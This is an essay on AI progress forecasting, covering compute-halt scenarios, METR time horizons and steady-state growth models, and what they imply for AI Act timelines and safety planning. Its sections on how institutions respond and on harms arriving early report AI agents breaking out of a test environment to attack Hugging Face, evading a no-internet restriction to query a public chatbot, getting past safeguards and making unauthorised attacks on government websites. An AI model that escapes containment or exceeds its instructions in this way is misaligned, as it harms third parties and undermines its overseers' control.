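The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is more detailed and follows the whole path instead of assuming a steady state. It forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, the first of which is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The original version of the model extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons, then adjusts it downwards for slower growth in compute and staff and upwards for AI's help with AI research.

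The model's developers have used it to calculate what happens if compute for training and experiments stops growing. With parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 if nothing interrupts compute growth. It arrives in 2039 if growth stops at the start of 2027, and in March 2031 if growth stops at the start of 2029, a delay of only about a year. Later stages also slow down. The gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence is normally 1.3 years in this version of the model, but it grows to four years with the 2029 halt and well over five with the 2027 halt.

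The delays differ so much because a company keeps the compute it already has when growth stops. The day after a halt, its researchers can run as many experiments as the day before. They lack only the machines that would have arrived later, a shortfall that starts small and grows every month. By contrast, confiscating half of the company's experimental compute would immediately cut the pace of algorithmic progress by 24 percent at a λ of 0.4.

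The developers explain the fourfold slowdown after a 2027 halt in compute growth with a rough calculation. They attribute about 70 percent of the growth in research effort to experimental compute and the rest to people. Without compute growth, software progress would average about half its normal rate over the first twelve years and eventually fall to 30 percent. Larger training runs, which supply roughly half of overall progress, would stop contributing at once, so overall progress would average about a quarter of its normal rate over those twelve years.

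In the compute-only model, with λ and β at 1 and compute frozen, AI progress that used to take six months takes 1.8 years, a year's worth takes 7 years, and two years' worth takes 73 years. A halt therefore delays a milestone that is already close only a little, but can delay a slightly more distant one by decades. The delays are much shorter in the AI Futures Model because human researchers keep joining and AI keeps taking over more of the work.

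Some of these calculations may have the timing of the slowdown wrong, because certain algorithms become useful only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that saves about 10 percent of compute in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If much algorithmic progress is of this kind, part of it would end as soon as training runs stopped growing. He guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

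The dates also depend on a model with many uncertain parts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That shift is larger than the one caused by stopping compute growth in 2027.

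The forecasters have since reduced their reliance on that parameter. In a 2026 update, AI Futures, the group behind the model, added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The update also simulates the leading model's training run, which adds a delay like the one Ord describes. The delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The simulation also lets the group study policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

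The 2030 baseline is also out of date. By early 2026, AI Futures had reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the new date is right, a halt in compute growth at the start of 2027 would come about a year and a half before the milestone. Its effect would probably be closer to the old estimate for a 2029 halt than to the one for a 2027 halt, delaying the Automated Coder by a year or two rather than nine.

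### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

Compute is still growing, but by some measures more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

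Growth at the frontier has been even faster. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These rates cannot all continue. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year and world capacity grew 2.6-fold, the share of world capacity used by each run would almost double every year. Like the rising share of American workers in research, this can sustain growth for a while but has to end.

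If growth in training compute slowed to the growth rate of world capacity, the half-life would still be only about 9 months at a λ of 1, or 22 months at 0.4. The steady-state formula would be a reasonable approximation for a slowdown of that size, and it predicts that progress would fall to about 60 percent of its old pace.

Time horizons have grown much faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the trend up to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements for METR that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new measurements put the time horizon of OpenAI's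 GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend.

Compute cannot explain the roughly twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic. In the proportional model, the growth rate of time horizons can double only if the growth rate of compute doubles or another parameter changes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that compute growth has not accelerated, whereas the supply of research labour has, because AI does more of the work. He concludes that the speed-up rules out strong versions of the view that compute limits everything. He considers it more plausible that compute could become the limit later.

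Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The speed-up may also have causes other than AI labour. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed the faster trend to companies rapidly shifting compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending. This would be a level effect like the one Jones describes for education. The November figures show no slowdown yet, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

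Time-horizon measurements have become less reliable. Before the November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in early 2026, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the case for a constant γ, which requires each doubling of the time horizon to take the same increase in effective compute. It does not explain away the recent acceleration, because leading models now reach task lengths well above the 2-to-30-minute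 range.

A stronger reason for caution is that success on METR's tasks may transfer poorly to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real research and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He says the gap is widening. If he is right, the acceleration in time horizons greatly overstates the acceleration in useful research, though METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic is not based on time horizons alone.

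The forecasts from 2025 have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. The main exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario that members of AI Futures published in April 2025. In its 2026 update, AI Futures estimated that actual progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

Nobody has yet tested the central prediction of Whitfill and colleagues, because the slowdown they assumed does not begin until about 2028. Their assumption that only compute drives algorithmic progress has fit the evidence poorly so far, and it matters most if compute growth stops. If AI comes to do most AI research, progress on a fixed stock of chips could speed up or fade, depending on r, but either way it would start faster than the compute-only model allows.

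Their projected dates have become outdated faster than their theory. Going from a time horizon of one working week to one working month takes about two more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-month time horizon around the middle of 2027, before the assumed slowdown began to delay progress.

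## When do steady-state forecasts mislead safety and policy planning?

If AI reaches a one-month time horizon around mid-2027, the European Union's main rules for high-risk AI will still be several months from taking effect. Whether a steady-state forecast helps policymakers depends on how long the transition lasts compared with the time they need to act.

### How long institutions take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations start in stages, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing loans, were to apply from August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The amendment entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, days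 before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Technical standards were part of the problem. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before they had to comply. The deadline for high-risk AI built into products is even later, 2 August 2028. The EU can act faster when a rule is narrow. The same amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the ban's starting date as 2 December 2026, a little over four months after publication.

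Companies can stop work much faster than governments can pass laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced better safeguards on 18 August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September another agent, which should have had no internet access, found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training again and resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports, outside evaluators said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

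Under OpenAI's August procedures, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Yet most of the company's written safety rules dated from 2023, and it was still rewriting them in August 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

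The next table compares these periods with two half-lives from earlier sections, 8 months for an AI laboratory whose compute triples every year and 17 years for an economy whose research input grows by 4 percent a year. The last two columns give the share of the gap to a new steady state that closes within each period.

| Process | Time taken | AI laboratory | National economy |
|---|---|---|---|
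| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 3% | 0.1% |
| Amending the AI Act | 8 months | about half | 3% |
| Age of OpenAI's safety rules at the rewrite | about 3 years | 96% | 11% |
| AI Act, entry into force to high-risk rules | 3 years 4 months | 97% | 12% |
| AI Act, proposal to high-risk rules | 6 years 8 months | over 99% | 23% |

A legislator can therefore use a steady-state formula for AI laboratories if no second shock arrives before the law is in place, which is a big assumption in this industry. OpenAI's safety staff, who have eleven days, can't use it. The national economy's transition takes more than four times as long as the whole history of the AI Act, so a steady-state forecast for the economy describes conditions that today's legislators will probably not face in office.

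### Disruption without faster long-run growth

A forecast that AI will leave long-run growth unchanged can be falsely reassuring, because large changes can still happen in the near term. In the standard model, a tenfold jump in research has no effect on long-run growth, but it puts technology 56 percent above its old path within a decade.

The labour market could change even more than output, and a growth rate would not show how. In the weak-link model with an elasticity of 0.3, AI that did all cognitive work for free would cause a one-time 19 percent increase in output. Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to normal. People would no longer be needed for cognitive work, which now accounts for about a third of GDP. Jones adds that wages could move in either direction. Automating three quarters of a radiologist's tasks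 can raise radiologists' pay because the remaining tasks become more valuable, while drivers whose entire job disappears would earn less.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) compares three views of the future of work and argues that there is reason to start acting without knowing which is right. This argument is convincing for cheap measures that would help under all three views. It is less convincing for a policy like a job guarantee, whose cost and value depend on how many people lose their jobs and how quickly.

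### A crossed threshold is not a date

People can also read too much into the absence of a steady state. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three conditions that are easy to confuse. A feedback loop exists when a technology helps to improve itself, as most technologies arguably do. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means capabilities reach infinity at a finite date. Others use the term for years of progress compressed into months, which could happen without capabilities ever becoming infinite.

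An economy that meets even the strict condition may still be far from an explosion. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulations, an economy slightly above the threshold takes about 16 years to reach the singularity, and one with a weaker feedback loop could take a century. Below the threshold, a large initial jump in research could still produce several years' worth of progress in one year before fading.

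For planning, the date when growth becomes very fast is more useful than the date when income becomes infinite. Jones says in Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024) that growth of 10 percent a year would be "just as good as a singularity". In the fast calibration of his model with Tonetti, growth passes 10 percent around 2035, more than twenty years before income becomes infinite. A treasury using that calibration would need to prepare for the earlier date.

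### GDP is a late warning

Forecasters who expect slow economic growth often expect rapid AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI would improve. Jones, for example, argues that growth will be modest over the next decade or two, but he accepts that capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, as Conversable Economist points out.

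AI capabilities can grow much faster than their measured economic effects. In 2026, METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, while AI had added around half a percent to US productivity since 2019. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that any lasting economic effect of current systems would probably take years to appear in the data. A government that waited for annual growth of 3 percent before preparing for advanced AI would wait until about 2080 in Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration.

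GDP is still the right measure for some purposes. Tax revenue depends on it, and slow growth is evidence that firms have not yet handed much work to machines. But GDP is almost no help in judging whether an AI system can break into a bank's computer systems.

### Why policies that change input growth work slowly

A limit on compute growth leaves existing chips running, so halting growth shortly before a milestone delays the milestone only a little. Officials who judge such a policy after twelve months could easily conclude that it has failed, even though most of its effect is still to come.

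Algorithms also keep improving while lawmakers deliberate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate that every four and a half months, better software alone halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 12 over 16 months, the length of time by which the EU postponed its high-risk rules. After a similar delay, a law that covered only models above a fixed amount of training compute would miss many models as capable as those its drafters meant to cover.

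A pause works differently because it stops the research itself. It takes effect immediately, but research also recovers immediately when the pause ends, because the company still has its chips and algorithms. The company gains only the time the pause lasted. The value of that time depends on how people use it, and OpenAI's August safeguards lasted about a month before an agent got past them.

### Might harms arrive before benefits?

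Jones argues that weak links delay AI's economic benefits but may bring its harms forward, because strengthening one link in a chain achieves little if the others stay weak, while breaking just one can do great damage. His example is someone using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. As for the benefits, Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, expected profound change over the next 25 years, but not necessarily over the next five.

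In the weak-link model, losing most software lowers output far more than making software free raises it. With an elasticity of 0.3, free software raises output by only 0.9 percent, while an attack that destroyed 90 percent of the software supply would cut output by about half if nothing else changed. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain is 2 percent and the loss 15 percent. A real attack would be temporary and people would find ways around the damage, but firms can substitute less in a week than over several years, which makes the initial loss worse.

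Recent events fit this argument fairly well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the agents' attacks had affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

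So the ability to do serious damage arrived before any large gain in output. However, the damage has been small compared with GDP, and the agents were exceeding their instructions, not helping a criminal. GDP may also be the wrong comparison, because it misses some benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more than faster growth.

Attackers have weak links too. Somebody who wants to release a dangerous virus needs materials, laboratory skills and a way to spread it, and AI that helps with only one step may not help much. Jones's argument is therefore strongest where the whole attack is digital, but defenders in computer security can also use AI and may keep pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that defence is harder in biology once an attack has begun, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture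 vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Harms may well come first in computer security, but starting late on defences would probably do more damage in biology.

### What steady states do well

Planners have good reasons to start with the steady state, even when it isn't enough on its own. The formula λn/β uses only three numbers, so planners can easily see which of them a policy would have to change to affect long-run growth. Simulating a path also requires assumptions about its starting point and about research spending in every future year.

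Researchers can also use steady-state conditions to decide what to measure. AI companies could check both of Tadepalli's conditions for a software explosion using growth rates from their own records, without running a simulation.

When convergence is fast, the steady state is a good forecast. If the growth of an AI company's compute falls from threefold to 2.6-fold a year, most of the adjustment is over within two years when λ is 1. For decisions that last several decades, such as building power stations or training scientists, the steady state matters even when convergence is slow.

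Spending on safety is partly in this category. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, the usual order of magnitude in US policy, then avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or roughly 5 percent of GDP a year over two decades. As Jones acknowledges, the calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, so it supports taking the problem seriously but doesn't set a budget. He thinks $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, would be easy to justify. The total does not depend on when the danger arrives, so if the risk fell within five years instead of twenty, the same reasoning would justify spending four times as much each year.

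### False precision in simulated dates

Simulations give planners the dates they want, but those dates can be much less certain than they look. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that full automation of AI research would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. It uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. These values are averages across three fields of AI research, where the 90 percent intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21.

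The table keeps β and the initial pace of software progress the same and changes only r.

| Returns to research, r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 2.09 | 5 months |
| 1.39 (central estimate) | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years |
| 1.07 | 7 years |
| 1 or less | never |

The central case takes 15 months in the table and 17 in the paper, mainly because the paper allots four and a half months to the first doubling, while in the table progress already speeds up during that doubling. Every value of r above 1 in the table lies within all three intervals, and two of the intervals also include values below 1. The paper acknowledges this uncertainty and the bottlenecks that the calculation ignores, but its estimate of "a year and a half" is easier to remember than an interval.

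The range is still useful to a legislature that doesn't know r. The AI Act will have taken almost seven years from proposal to the application of its high-risk rules. A legislature that took as long over a new law would finish too late in nearly all the accelerating cases.

### What to ask of a forecast

A planner should check whether a forecast assumes that the economy or laboratory starts on a balanced path, because this assumption can distort estimates of r and the baseline for measuring AI's effects. The forecast should also give the half-life of convergence to the steady state or, if the model has no steady state, the time until growth reaches a specified rate.

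The most useful dates for safety work are when AI will reach named capability levels, such as OpenAI's Critical level, because safeguards have to be ready by then. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and must be in place when AI can complete month-long tasks, or about 160 hours of work. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times during those 18 months, so work has to start when the time horizon is 5 hours. If they double every seven months, work can wait until the time horizon is 27 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was already about a working week, or 40 hours, in November 2026. Anyone who started then would finish about eleven months late on the faster trend and four months late on the slower one.

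A forecaster should therefore be able to show what happens if a capability arrives a year early or a policy takes effect a year late. A plan that works only when both are on schedule needs a faster fallback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

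Much of that evidence exists only inside AI companies. The paper therefore asks policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and independent auditors on:

- how companies divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, which is necessary for estimating r
- the share of research contributions that AI produces, and the pace of improvements in algorithms
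- how companies decide to expand internal use of AI researchers, how they oversee those systems, and what incidents occur

According to the paper, existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify which indicators to report. Some companies voluntarily publish a few of these indicators, but unevenly. The paper proposes the strictest requirements for companies with the most capable AI researchers, and suggests that policymakers consider placing independent supervisors inside some of them, much as US regulators do at nuclear plants.

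How often laboratories report matters as much as what they report. With a half-life of 8 months, about two thirds of a laboratory's response to a shock is over within a year, so an annual report would come too late to be of much use. Quarterly figures would be better, but even a quarter is too long for decisions about individual training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so that evidence is produced for each decision rather than on a fixed schedule. OpenAI describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration. On the same day, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).
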